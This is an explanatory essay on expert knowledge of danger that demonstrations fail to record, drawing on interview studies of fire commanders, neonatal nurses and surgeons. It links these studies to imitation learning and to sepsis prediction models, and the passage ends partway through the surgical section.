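# Expert Knowledge About Danger That Demonstrations Do Not Show

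## Tacit knowledge, expert interviews and learning from demonstrations

People who do dangerous work, such as firefighters, surgeons and mine clearers, learn which signs come before trouble, which actions to avoid, and what happens in the rare cases when everything fails. Psychologists try to uncover this knowledge by interviewing them and watching them work. Engineers train machines on recordings of skilled people, but much of this knowledge does not appear in the recordings.

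*Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes a fire officer in command at an incident who ordered the crowd to move back because the officer remembered a billboard crashing into the street after fire burned away its supports. A camera would have recorded an officer moving onlookers, as officers do at many fires, and then an empty street, with nothing to link the order to a billboard.

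Such a film is a demonstration, which records what an expert could observe and what they did during a task, but not why they did it.

### Knowing without being able to tell

Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His plainest example is a cyclist who can keep their balance but has no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they do it. Tacit knowledge in this sense is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot.

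Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person attends to a whole (the ride, the stroke, the patient's illness) and relies on many small particulars to do so. A batsman watches the ball and relies on the feel of the bat; if he looks at the bat instead, he misplays the stroke. The particulars have meaning only through what they add to the whole, so a person cannot list them while attending to the whole, and stopping to list them spoils the performance.

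Polanyi cites an experiment on sensing danger in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The people learned to expect the shock at the right moments, but when the experimenters asked them which syllables came before it, they named the wrong ones.

Some tacit knowledge can still be made explicit. Polanyi says that people can often observe the particulars easily once somebody has picked them out, and that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. But he thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has practised every fragment must still learn to combine them. Medical students can read a list of a disease's symptoms in a textbook, but the list is no use to them until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. An expert's explanation can therefore supply particulars that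 a learner would have missed and still leave the learner far from having the skill.

The sociologist Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, complains that Polanyi mystifies the subject, and divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason. People keep it secret, or an expert does not realise what the other person needs to know and so never mentions it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person picks it up by living among its members. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable requires collective knowledge. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book on the subject, Taber (2013) reports the comparison behind this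 idea, in which the brains in a society are connected somewhat as the neurones are within one brain.

Collins holds that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic tacit knowledge. He sees no present way to spell out the collective kind, though he does not rule out that a future science of social life could do it. In practice the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who lacks them, so a trainee cannot tell whether a silent veteran is unable to explain something or has not thought of it. This difference matters a good deal when the knowledge is about danger. The officer with the billboard could give the reason, so in that case asking would have been enough to get the missing knowledge.

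### Cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of interview and observation methods for finding the right questions to ask experts and learning what they notice, judge and decide. Older forms of task analysis broke a job into subtasks that an observer could see. This approach became less informative as machines took over the visible work and left people to watch displays and decide when to step in. *Introduction to Cognitive Task Analysis* (2000) defines CTA as an extension of the older techniques to the knowledge, thought processes and goals that underlie observable performance.

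Builders of computer systems meant to reason like experts and designers of training courses both wanted this information. In a report for the US Army, Klein and MacGregor thought both groups tended to force expertise into a ready-made form, with system builders reducing it to rules and course designers dividing it into ever smaller sub-skills. They compared expertise to fluency in a language, which nobody can explain by adding up phonetic rules, syntax and vocabulary. Researchers have since developed many alternatives, and Sieck's *What is Cognitive Task Analysis?* cites a count of more than 100 methods.

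In a think-aloud study, the researcher asks a person to speak all their thoughts while solving a problem. The method's great advantage is that it captures thoughts as they occur, but it works worst on an expert's most familiar tasks, because practice has made them fast and automatic and left little to say. Asking "why" can also prompt more elaborate reasoning than the person actually used. Emergencies can't be scheduled for study, and Klein and MacGregor note that people handling a real one are usually unwilling to narrate it.

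Observation with recall partly solves this problem. The researcher films the expert at work and later plays back the film, pausing to ask what the expert noticed and was thinking at each point. The film prompts the expert's memory and the questions do not interrupt the work, but the questions start from whatever happened on the day of filming.

The critical decision method (CDM) replaces live observation with retrospective interviews. Klein (2020), in *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools*, describes it as a set of probes about a non-routine incident, which the interviewer and the expert go over several times. Klein and his colleagues developed it in studies of fire commanders, loosely following the psychologist John Flanagan's 1954 critical incident technique. The method uses non-routine incidents because an expert's knowledge of routine work has become automatic and hard to report, while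 in a wholly new situation the expert is a novice. The useful incidents fall between these extremes. They went well only because somebody experienced was there, and they demand enough expertise to make it visible.

### The steps of a CDM interview

Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, divide the interview into four passes, which they call sweeps. The interviewer first asks for an incident that tested the expert. The expert must have personally made the decisions, and those decisions must have affected the outcome. Klein and MacGregor look for cases that might have defeated someone with less experience, and they welcome mistakes, which give good evidence of how people use knowledge. They prefer incidents from the previous three months, though they found that memory for vivid ones seemed quite good after a year or more. The expert then tells the whole story, with as little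 interruption as possible.

In a sample account in their report, a fire chief describes an incident from 18 months before the interview. He had never dealt with a tanker fire before. He reached a motorway ramp in the morning rush hour and found a tanker of jet fuel on its side, ruptured lengthwise and burning, with a second tanker about fifty feet behind it.

The interviewer and the expert then build a timeline, often on paper or with movable notes. The interviewer tells the story back and invites corrections to establish the order of events, which matters more than clock times. In Klein and MacGregor's interview guide, the interviewer also marks any fact that the expert learned only later, which helps keep hindsight out of the account. In the chief's case, about thirty seconds passed between his arrival and his first radio calls from the scene. Much later, when he thought the fire was more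 or less under control, a storm sewer behind him exploded into flame.

Once the turning points are fixed, the interviewer goes back through them slowly, asking what the expert saw, heard or smelled, what it meant, what the goal was at that moment, and whether the scene brought an earlier case to mind. The answers identify cues, the perceptible signs that an expert uses to judge a situation. The chief said that he "breathed a sigh of relief" on seeing the long rupture, because a tank split in half would have been more likely to explode. Someone watching a film of the scene could see the rupture clearly and not know that it was good news.

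Klein and MacGregor also ask why the expert did not choose a different course of action. They count any moment when another course was open as a decision point, even if only a less experienced person would have taken it. The chief would not let his crew advance until streams of water were in place to protect them, since the truck's side fuel tanks or other pockets of fuel could still explode. The interviewer also notes whether new information added to the expert's understanding of the situation or overturned it. When the sewer blew, the chief realised that burning fuel had got into the system, called another alarm, and put the next chief to arrive in charge of the sewers.

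In the last pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the expert had not acted, how a novice would have behaved, and what the expert would do differently now or advise somebody else to do. Klein and MacGregor found the first of these among the more useful questions, because the answers revealed what the expert had been expecting.

When time is short, researchers may use applied cognitive task analysis, a streamlined set of interviews. The expert first divides a task into three to seven steps, and the interviewer then asks standard questions about expertise. For example, the interviewer asks about occasions when the expert's own judgement conflicted with what the equipment indicated. This question is an efficient way to get people talking about danger.

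Whatever the method, the researcher gets an elicited explanation, which is what an expert says about cues, reasons and dangers when asked. Klein and MacGregor admit that the cues behind rapid, recognition-based decisions were particularly hard to obtain because the experts had less conscious access to them. People can also misremember or supply a reason after the fact.

### How a machine learns by imitation

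A machine can learn from demonstrations without anyone interviewing the expert. In imitation learning, engineers train a system to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. They divide each recording into moments and pair what the expert could perceive with what the expert did next. For a driver, they might pair a camera image from the car with the angle of the steering wheel. The system receives an image and produces an angle, which at first is little better than a guess. A training program measures how far each angle is from the driver's and adjusts the system's internal numbers slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the system produces plausible angles for new images, provided they are similar enough to those in the recordings.

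Learning from demonstrations can pass on some knowledge that nobody can state. Polanyi's cyclist cannot explain how to balance, but instruments can record how far the bicycle leans and how the handlebars turn in response, and a machine may learn the relation between them. A good recording may well capture somatic knowledge better than an interview.

The weakness of learning from demonstrations is that training rewards matching the expert's action, whatever the reason for it. Suppose a driver brakes outside a school because children step out between parked cars, and the school sign is nearly always in view in the recordings. A system that brakes for the sign will match the driver almost perfectly until it comes to a street with children and no sign. Mistakes can also compound. A small steering error brings the car closer to the kerb than the driver ever let it come. The recordings hold no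 examples from there, so the next error is likely to be larger. Engineers can fix some of this by having an expert supply the correct action for states the machine has reached. For dangerous states, that means letting the machine get into them, at least in simulation.

A safety constraint forbids certain states or actions whatever the task. A delivery robot's goal changes with every parcel, but it must never drive down a staircase, even to save time. Experts follow such constraints in safe demonstrations without stating them. A courier who walks around a lawn may be obeying a rule or taking the quicker route. If the courier's only goal was speed and crossing the lawn would have been quicker, the detour is evidence of a rule. Inverse constraint learning formalizes this reasoning to infer the constraints an expert obeyed from safe demonstrations and a known goal.

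### Three ways for danger to go missing

Anyone who wants to know how much a demonstration reveals about danger can put three questions to it.

An unrecorded cue is a sign the expert relied on that the record either lacks or does not mark as important. For example, a cook takes a pan of oil off the heat when the smell turns sharp. A video does not capture the smell. It may well show the first wisp of smoke at the edge of the frame, but nothing distinguishes that wisp from the steam off the next pot.

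A demonstration does not show whether an expert avoided an action because it was dangerous. Suppose someone cleaning a bathroom with bleach leaves the acidic limescale remover in the cupboard because mixing the two releases chlorine gas. A video of the cleaning would look the same if they had left the limescale remover there because the bottle was empty.

Demonstrations may never reach some dangerous states. A driver who slows down before every frosty bend does not skid, so a winter of recordings contains no skid and no recovery from one. Recordings of a more careful driver miss more of these situations.

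These gaps need different remedies. A better sensor might detect the smell of the oil, but no sensor will record the reason for leaving a bottle in a cupboard, and more hours of careful driving will mostly add examples without skids. The CDM probes fit the gaps fairly well: questions about cues for the oil, questions about alternatives for the bottle, and "what if" questions for the skid. The skid is also the hardest for an interviewer, because a driver who has always slowed down in time may never have skidded, and can then only repeat what other people have reported or guess what is likely.

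## Fire commanders: recognising danger without comparing options

Fire commanders get into the dangerous situations that a careful driver avoids, although any one commander may face the worst of them only once. In 1985 the US Army paid for a study of how commanders decide what to do when they have only seconds. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, expected officers short of time to compare only two options. They thought this hypothesis was radical, but the officers usually considered just one option.

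### Why the researchers stopped riding along

At first the researchers went out on calls with fire crews. The few trips they made gave them a sense of how crews work at a fire, but they soon stopped because the trips weren't producing enough data to justify paying observers to stand by for such rare events.

An observer or a camera can record only what happens during a shift. The interviewers could draw on about 600 years of firefighting, because the 26 officers had served an average of 23 years each. They collected 32 incidents, 19 of them from the previous year and one more than 25 years old. In the oldest, a lieutenant had led a crew into a smoke-filled upstairs hallway. After about ten minutes, the smoke at the far end lifted and the hallway cleared, but then the smoke began to come down again. The lieutenant recognised a backdraft, in which trapped gases build up and can explode, and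 shouted to his men to get out. The hallway exploded before they had all left, but nobody was seriously hurt.

According to Klein and colleagues, a firefighter is unlikely to see more than one backdraft in a career, if any. A newcomer could easily mistake the clearing smoke for a good sign. Most demonstrations would never include a backdraft, so years of film from ordinary fires might contain nothing to correct the mistake.

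Small cameras have since made it unnecessary to keep observers on call. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, used first-person video of real incidents in the UK and found that officers' decisions departed markedly from the models behind their official guidance. FireRescue1's *Helmet camera study improves lifesaving decisions for firefighters* describes the decisions as often intuitive and influenced by similar incidents in the officers' past. The researchers still relied on the officers' recollections, using the footage to guide them. Helmet cameras also record only the fires that occur while someone is wearing one.

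### Decisions that the officers did not notice making

The 1985 interviews lasted about two hours each and followed an early form of the critical decision method. The researchers divided each incident into decision points, moments when the officer could have acted differently, whether or not the officer had thought of the alternative. They found 156 decision points, between one and ten per incident.

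Identifying the officers' decisions took a good deal of inference, because the officers rarely saw themselves as choosing anything. They felt they had done what the situation called for. When asked about alternatives, they usually couldn't think of any. The interviewers then asked what a novice might be foolish enough to try, and sometimes had to suggest an alternative themselves.

The researchers classed 127 of the 156 decision points, or 81%, as recognition, meaning that the officer saw the situation as typical of a familiar kind and knew from that what to do. This count includes three cases in which the officer remembered a particular earlier event, such as the falling billboard. In 18 cases, just under 12%, the officer compared options, usually on a single point such as safety or speed. In the other 11, the officer had to invent a course of action. The officers made 78% of the decisions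 in less than a minute.

These figures depend on the researchers' own coding. They did not formally test whether two people would code an incident the same way, and relied on colleagues to read and criticise each analysis. However, their questions made this result less likely, because they asked first for rules, calculations and comparisons, and looked for another kind of explanation only when the officer could give none of these. Klein and colleagues offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as proof of the theory. Klein (2008) reports that recognition generally accounted for 80% to 90% of decisions in the studies of fire commanders, and that other researchers have replicated this.

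Experts consider and reject some dangerous options, but many others never occur to them, so they have no rejection to remember. In one house fire, an officer sent a hose crew in through the front. Going round the back and breaking the windows might have been faster, but he had not considered it. He explained only when questioned that water from the back would have driven the fire further into the house. He then added that attacking from the back might be right if the house was empty or not worth saving, or if the fire threatened the buildings next door. A film of the crew entering by the front door would not show this rule or its exceptions, and an interviewer who asked only "What did you decide against?" would have missed them too.

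The officers also could not rely on recognition when a fire was unlike any they had fought. Of the 156 decision points, 22 came from a fire at an oil pumping station, where huge tanks burned in midwinter and the local crews had no similar experience. At 12 of those 22 points, they deliberated between options or invented a new one. They spent two days trying to work out what to do and a third day only planning. The fire took a week to contain, largely with the help of consultants who had dealt with fires of that size. Despite their years of service, the local chiefs could have told an interviewer very little on the first night about how to fight it.

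### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model to explain how people can act well without comparing options. In the version that Klein gives, the process starts with whether the situation is familiar. If it isn't, the officer looks for more information. If it is, four things come with the recognition:

- the cues that matter
- what to expect next
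- which goals are realistic
- a typical action

In the simplest case, the officer carries out the typical action at once. Klein and MacGregor give the example of a commander who realises that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor, and calls for more crews. If there is time, the officer first imagines carrying the action out, which Klein calls mental simulation. If the action works in the simulation, the officer goes ahead with it. If it nearly works, the officer adjusts it, and if it fails, the officer considers the next most typical action. The officer looks for the first action that will do, because the fire would keep growing during a search for the best one.

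A rescue shows the whole sequence. A woman had fallen from an overpass and lay face down, barely conscious, across the supports of a road sign above a motorway. Two of the crew had climbed out to hold her. The lieutenant first thought of the standard harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over and saw that it would endanger her and his men. Fastening it from behind would strain her back. A second standard device, a strap, had the same faults. He then thought of the ladder belt that firefighters wear, which buckles easily from behind, and sent for it less than a minute after he had arrived.

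A film of the rescue would show a crew fetching a belt, fastening it and then fumbling with a strap that the lieutenant wanted to add to lift the woman. It would not show the harness, or the dangers that made him start with the belt. But the belt was not a good choice, because it was made for firefighters in heavy coats. The woman slid through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The lieutenant realised afterwards that a rope around her wrists, which he had never considered, would have held her.

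The fire study examined how officers made decisions and did not set out to measure how good those decisions were. Klein cites separate evidence on decision quality from chess, where the first moves players thought of were much better than chance would predict. This supports the claim that experienced people tend to think of a usable option first, though chess is much more orderly than a fire.

### When an expectation fails

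In the model, recognising a situation also gives the officer expectations about how it will develop. If events violate them, the officer has probably misread the situation and must reassess it. Klein and colleagues found three decision points at which this kind of mismatch prompted a change of plan, one of which has become a training story.

A captain led a crew on the ground floor of a burning house. They sprayed the flames they could see, but the room stayed unusually hot. It was also unusually quiet, which the captain could tell because he habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open. "There was something wrong," he told the interviewers. He ordered the crew out, and the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement.

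This is one man's recollection, ten years after the event, and the details vary between accounts. In the main text of the study, the floor fell within a minute of the crew's leaving. In the fuller account in its appendix, the captain was still inside when it fell, looking for a man he believed was missing, and he escaped through a window. Fire Engineering's later *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* describes him as a lieutenant and states that everyone had reassembled outside before the collapse.

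The main text also says he credited a "sixth sense", but the appendix attributes that phrase to another officer, who evacuated a dance hall two or three minutes before its floor gave way. That officer described a strange feeling of being alone, but he also mentioned a warm wooden floor, rising heat and the sound of fire crackling below. Interviewers can sometimes identify the ordinary cues behind a hunch.

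In the captain's case, a thermometer and a microphone could have recorded the heat and the quiet, but not how loud he expected such a hot fire to be. The quiet was alarming only compared with that expectation. The captain did not know what was wrong when he gave the order. The researchers explained it as a mismatch between the heat, the sound and the effect of the water, once everybody knew where the fire had been.

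### One fire in two columns

The table gives a closer comparison for a fire at a plastics factory, which the captain described less than a month later. The left column lists what a helmet camera and a radio log could have recorded, and the right column lists what the captain added.

| Camera and radio log | Interview |
|---|---|
| 21:36. A crew reaches a two-storey brick factory with its front alight. The captain calls for two more engines. | He called them mainly because the area had a poor water supply. He expected an easy fire. |
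| The captain hands over command to a chief and climbs to the roof. He calls to his driver, who answers. | The answer sounded very far away, which was his first clue that the building was not what it seemed. A large single-storey section lay behind the front, hidden from the street. |
| The crew cut holes in the rear roof, and flames come out. | The flames came straight up with the force of water from a hose. He inferred a huge fire below, fed by something other than wood or paper. |
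| The crew leave the rear roof. | The roof felt spongy. A crewman reported it and the captain checked it himself. |
| The captain radios a short report. The chief replies, "command clear". | The captain had meant that the fire was far worse than it looked. He doubted that the chief, who hardly knew him, had understood. |
| The captain climbs down and talks to the chief. 21:55. The chief calls a second alarm. | He went down to repeat the report face to face. With his regular chief, he said, a few words would have been enough. |

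The recording could well include the driver's distant voice, but nothing would mark it as important, and it could not capture the feel of the roof. Film of the crew leaving the roof would look much the same whether they were in danger or had finished their work, and the camera would have left with them before any collapse.

The interview also had a limit here. Klein and colleagues point out that all roofs can feel spongy to inexperienced firefighters, who learn the difference only by walking on both spongy and solid ones. Similarly, they note that the rule "Get out if the roof is about to collapse" is sound but almost useless to a novice, who cannot tell when it applies. They looked for rules that a complete beginner could safely follow without regard to context, and found none.

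Their analysis also includes a cue that was the absence of an expected change. When water reaches the heart of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. At the factory it did not, and the officer concluded that the fire was burning further inside. A video would have shown the unchanged smoke but not why it mattered.

### Which cues a sensor could record

*Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* describes a later set of interviews with 30 officers, half in the UK and half in Nigeria. The researchers examined 134 decision points and listed 41 cues in five groups. Eleven cues, such as a cracked wall, concern safety. Fourteen, such as smoke colour, indicate the nature of the problem. Seven are environmental, five come from the behaviour of victims and bystanders, and four help settle questions of command.

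By a rough count, a camera, microphone, thermometer, wind gauge or flow meter could record half of the 41 cues, including the size and movement of the flames, the texture of the smoke, the heat of a room and people's cries for help. Another quarter, such as the height of the building and the distance to a hydrant, are available from maps, building records and dispatch logs. Smell would need a chemical sensor. Most of the rest are conclusions about whether the roof may collapse, where the fire is centred or how far it could spread. No instrument measures these directly, and an officer reaches them by combining other cues.

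A recording can show a cue but not what the cue means. One British crew commander described smoke that comes out of an opened door and then suddenly sucks back in. He said this means the fire is short of oxygen and the crew should pull the door shut. A camera could film the smoke and the closing door, but a machine would need many such scenes to connect the two, and it might never see the explosion that the crew were preventing. The officers also weighed the same cue differently. One took a crowd shouting for help as a strong sign of a serious fire, while another warned that crowds make small fires look worse than they are. The researchers concluded that working out what cues implied was harder than noticing them.

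Sensors can also detect dangers that an expert misses. At a chemical plant fire in the 1985 study, a chief had to judge when overheated tanks were cool enough for his crews to switch from water to foam. He said he knew when but couldn't explain how, and compared the judgement to cooking. He did name some cues, including heat waves above the tanks, swelling in their sides, the sound of water striking them and the feel of the metal under his hand. His crews put the fire out within 40 minutes of starting the foam. Meanwhile, foam and flammable liquid had been draining into the basement of the building next door, and nobody noticed until a routine gas meter reading showed that the basement could explode.

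## Neonatal nurses: early signs of illness that textbooks did not give

The fire officers made most of their decisions in less than a minute, but in a neonatal intensive care unit, which treats premature and very sick newborns, danger may build over several hours while a nurse watches. The infant cannot describe symptoms, and the first signs of a deadly illness can look much like the ordinary problems of premature birth.

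In 1993 Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used the critical decision method (CDM) with nurses in these units to find the concrete signs behind their intuition. The study covered sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to an infection. In one incident, two nurses judged the same signs in an infant differently. A complete recording of the infant would have shown all the evidence both nurses had, but not why they disagreed.

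*Using a Sociotechnical Model to Understand Challenges with Sepsis Recognition* (Karavite, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 31 clinicians, 11 of them nurses, at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. Every participant brought up the infant's own baseline. Most of these infants have vital signs outside the normal range, so standard thresholds are of little use. A nurse has to learn what is usual for each baby, including how alert it is. Nurses are in the best position to do so because they look after one or two infants for 12 hours at a time.

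Some experienced nurses could explain a worry in detail, while others had only a "gut feeling", which colleagues generally trusted. In *Nurses' Decisions, Irreducible Uncertainty and Maximizing Nurses' Contribution to Patient Safety*, Thompson and Yang (2009) object to treating intuition as the mark of an expert nurse, because intuitive decisions are prone to bias. Colleagues can check a named sign more easily than a feeling. Naming the sign may also help a nurse speak up. In the Philadelphia interviews, reluctance to raise vague concerns was one of the factors that complicated the cases of late recognition.

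Children's Hospital of Philadelphia has put some of this knowledge in writing. In *Evaluating Signs/Symptoms Concerning for Infection*, it instructs the nurse and the clinician who orders treatment to discuss whether a sign is a change from baseline and what else could explain it. The signs include a change in the support an infant needs from its incubator. A baby's temperature can stay steady because the incubator is supplying more heat, and a chart of temperatures alone would then look reassuring.

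### What the textbooks left out

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) applied the CDM to necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that kills part of the bowel and often perforates it. At the time, the disease affected between 1% and 7.7% of infants admitted to neonatal intensive care in the United States and killed 20% to 40% of those who developed it. Klein Associates (1993), the research firm behind the study, had argued in its grant proposal that early detection depended on nurses, who had to notice subtle signs and speak up for the infant.

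The 19 nurses came from three hospitals. Fourteen were highly experienced, averaging ten years in neonatal intensive care, and their managers had named them as experts in assessing patients. The other five had one to three years in such a unit. Each nurse first described a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease. The interviewers then asked for a false alarm and for a case the nurse had missed or mistaken for something else.

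Nursing textbooks already listed the common signs of the disease. But they often gave them as a single list, with early and late signs mixed together, and they concentrated on the belly and paid little attention to the rest of the infant. From the interviews, Militello sorted the signs into three groups:

- **Early signs in the gut:** a growing belly, undigested fluid that the nurse draws back from the stomach, visible loops of bowel, vomiting, and blood in the stool that only a chemical test reveals.
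- **Signs of infection:** poor circulation, a change in colour or activity, more pauses in breathing or spells of slow heartbeat, a change in the oxygen the infant needs, an unstable temperature, and "look of the baby".
- **Late signs in the gut:** a discoloured, hard or tender belly, no bowel sounds, visible blood in the stool, or a dramatic change in any of the early signs.

A single early sign means little because nearly every infant in the unit is likely to show one at some point. A swollen belly, for example, may only reflect an immature digestive system. A cluster of signs means more, as some invented figures show. Suppose 4 of every 100 infants develop the disease and all 4 have a swollen belly, but so do 48 of the other 96. An infant with a swollen belly then has about an 8% chance of having the disease (4 in 52). If all 4 sick infants also show signs of infection, but only 6 of those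 48 do, an infant with both has a 40% chance (4 in 10).

When a sign was out of range, experienced nurses searched the infant's chart for an innocent explanation rather than doing sums like the one above. They also knew which further signs to look for if the disease was developing. Gazarian (2012) found the same habit in *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review of eight studies that used the method, on subjects ranging from sick newborns to aggression in patients with brain injuries. Nurses followed patterns of faint signs over time and kept comparing the patient's present state with the previous one.

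### Watch, notify or act at once

Militello divided each incident wherever the nurse's assessment of the infant changed. There were 117 of these changes, an average of 3.8 per incident, and the researchers coded each at one of four levels of concern. The table shows how often nurses mentioned four of the signs at each level.

| Sign | Level 1 (28 shifts) | Level 2 (20 shifts) | Level 3 (43 shifts) | Level 4 (26 shifts) |
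|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing belly | 8 (29%) | 9 (45%) | 19 (44%) | 5 (19%) |
| Fluid drawn back from the stomach | 7 (25%) | 10 (50%) | 12 (28%) | 6 (23%) |
| Hidden blood in the stool | 3 (11%) | 8 (40%) | 8 (19%) | 3 (12%) |
| More pauses in breathing or slow heartbeats | no figure | 7 (35%) | 25 (58%) | 11 (42%) |

The early gut signs were most common at level 2, and the breathing and heart signs at level 3. This fits a sequence where gut trouble raises a suspicion and signs of infection then strengthen it. No sign came up in more than 58% of the shifts at any level, so a nurse who waited for one specific sign would often have waited too long. But the figures only include signs that nurses mentioned, and a nurse describing the final stage may not have repeated a sign from earlier in the story. The figures also combine correct suspicions with false alarms and missed cases, so they cannot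 show how well any sign predicts the disease.

Militello drew three rules from the interviews:

1. When one or two early gut signs appear, the nurse begins to suspect the disease. Concern is low, and the nurse looks for more trouble in the gut and for signs of infection.
2. When two or more early gut signs occur together with signs of infection, the nurse will usually notify a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that the team can stop feeding the infant and a doctor can examine it.
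3. When any late gut sign appears, the nurse notifies the doctor immediately.

Under the first rule, the nurse's thinking changes but the visible work hardly does. Suppose an infant's belly measures slightly larger at midnight. The nurse reads the chart, finds nothing to explain the change, and starts watching for blood in the stool and pauses in breathing. Both appear at three o'clock, and the nurse calls the doctor. A record of the nurse's actions would show three hours of routine care and then a call.

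An imitation learning system trained on such records would have only routine care to copy between midnight and three, the same care a healthy infant receives. With enough cases, it might learn to call at three, but the records would not show that the nurse became suspicious at midnight or what the nurse was checking for in the meantime. Militello did not report how often nurses took each kind of action at each level of concern, so this argument rests on the three rules.

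The rules would not be enough for a machine either. They give no clear instruction for an infant with three early gut signs and no sign of infection, or for one with a single gut sign and several signs of infection. Applying the rules also requires judging what counts as a change in colour or a bad "look", which the nurses learned to do at the cotside.

### Experience and coder agreement

Militello was surprised that the highly experienced nurses and the less experienced ones assessed the disease in much the same way. Militello suggested that the less experienced group was not inexperienced enough, because all five had been nursing for at least two years, which may be long enough to learn these strategies. A group of five is also too small to reveal anything but a large difference, and all the nurses chose their own incidents.

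The result weakens the claim that the rules capture something only experts know. Any competent nurse may learn them in the first couple of years, although a newcomer would still lack them, as would a machine trained on the textbooks of the time. In the Philadelphia interviews, clinicians said new nurses ranged from those alarmed by every change to those unaware of serious signs. These were the clinicians' opinions, and Karavite and colleagues did not test anyone's judgement.

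A second difficulty is the reliability of the coding. Two people independently coded 24 of the 117 shifts, and one person then coded the rest. Militello measured the two coders' agreement with kappa, a score on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.808 for the signs, 0.815 for the level of concern and 0.739 for whether the nurse suspected the disease, but only 0.495 for the nurse's actions. Karavite and colleagues were stricter in their own study, reviewing and redefining any code that scored below 0.6.

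The coders therefore agreed least about the nurses' actions, the one category that an outsider could have seen directly. They worked from transcripts of recollections, in which nurses may have passed quickly over their actions to explain their thinking. A film or a time-stamped chart would have been a better source for the actions, though the interview was better for learning about the nurses' concern.

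### A prediction model built on the clinicians' steps

The Philadelphia interviews were groundwork for a computer system to help staff recognise sepsis. Clinicians there often first pick out the "watchers", infants who might become infected, and then look among them for signs that one is getting worse. Cao, Masino and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning prediction models with clinical information needs*, built a model with the same two steps and compared it with a single model that took in everything at once.

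The researchers used 1,706 observations from 1,094 infants, half of them cases of sepsis. They kept 28 features that clinicians and nurses had called important and that the hospital's electronic records routinely held. Some of these measured change from an infant's baseline, such as the difference between its current heart rate and its average over the previous 24 hours.

The researchers trained the first stage on all 28 features, using records from 12 hours before staff recognised the infection. They trained the second stage on only 14 fast-changing features, mainly vital signs, from the time of recognition. An infant counted as positive only if both stages flagged it. The single model used all 28 features from the time of recognition. The researchers tested every model on infants held out of the training, using records from one hour before recognition. The table gives the results for XGBoost,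 a method that combines many small decision trees.

| Model | Sepsis cases flagged | Non-sepsis cases correctly left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 85% | 67% |
| Second stage alone | 77% | 74% |
| Both stages together | 72% | 84% |
| Single model | 77% | 83% |

The two-stage model missed five more of every hundred sepsis cases than the single model and was about as good at avoiding false alarms. The gap was wider with logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, where the two-stage model flagged 65% of cases and the single model flagged 76%. Cao and colleagues judged the two-stage model's sensitivity too low for clinical use.

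Part of the loss follows from the design. Both stages had to flag a sick infant, so together they could never catch more than the 77% of cases that the weaker stage flagged alone. The researchers set each stage's threshold separately and did no further training to make the two work together. The second stage also judged the vital signs without information about slow-changing risks, such as a tube in a large vein.

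Under Militello's third rule, a nurse who sees a late sign calls the doctor, however low the earlier concern was. The two-stage model could not raise an alarm for an infant that its first stage had cleared, whatever the infant's vital signs. It reproduced the outline of the clinicians' reasoning but left out the exceptions and second thoughts. Its poorer result is good evidence against making a model follow experts' steps in a rigid sequence, but weak evidence about the reasoning itself.

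The comparison also does not show that the interviews were useless, because both models used features that clinicians had picked out. Cao and colleagues did not test a model built without clinicians' advice, and they did not compare either model with the nurses. All the data came from one hospital. The data were also split evenly between cases and non-cases, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be on a ward. If one check in a hundred involved an infant with sepsis, about 4% of the single model's alarms would be correct, compared with 82% in the study.

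The researchers also left laboratory results out of both models, partly because a clinician who orders a test may already be worried. A model trained on those results could learn to treat the order itself as a sign of sepsis. It might then score well on old records but give no warning until someone at the cotside was already suspicious.

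## Surgeons: decision steps left out when experts teach

Surgeons often explain an operation while they perform it, because trainees learn partly by watching. A film of a teaching operation therefore includes the expert's commentary, unlike helmet-camera footage or a nurse's chart. Researchers at the University of Southern California compared what expert surgeons said while teaching with what surgeons said in interviews, and found that the teachers had left out most of their decisions.

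### Counting the missing steps

One study dealt with cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation for a patient who cannot breathe. The surgeon cuts through a membrane at the front of the throat and slides a tube into the windpipe. In 2010 the researchers filmed three experts teaching the procedure, then interviewed them about it using cognitive task analysis (CTA). They interviewed three more surgeons and drew up a reference list of 46 steps: 14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions.

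*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports that the experts left out an average of 71% of the knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions while teaching. They explained how to do only 13% of the actions. *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) includes a checklist for the same operation that gives this kind of explanation. The trainee learns to steady the windpipe with the weaker hand and then make a vertical cut 1.5 to 2.5 centimetres long.

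At the start of the CTA interview, the experts described the operation without prompting and covered an average of 44% of the list. The interviewer's questions raised this to 66%, so about a third of the list was still missing.

The omission rate for decisions is based on very little data. Three experts could each have mentioned five decisions, which makes 15 possible mentions, and they made about four. One more would have lowered the rate by almost seven percentage points.

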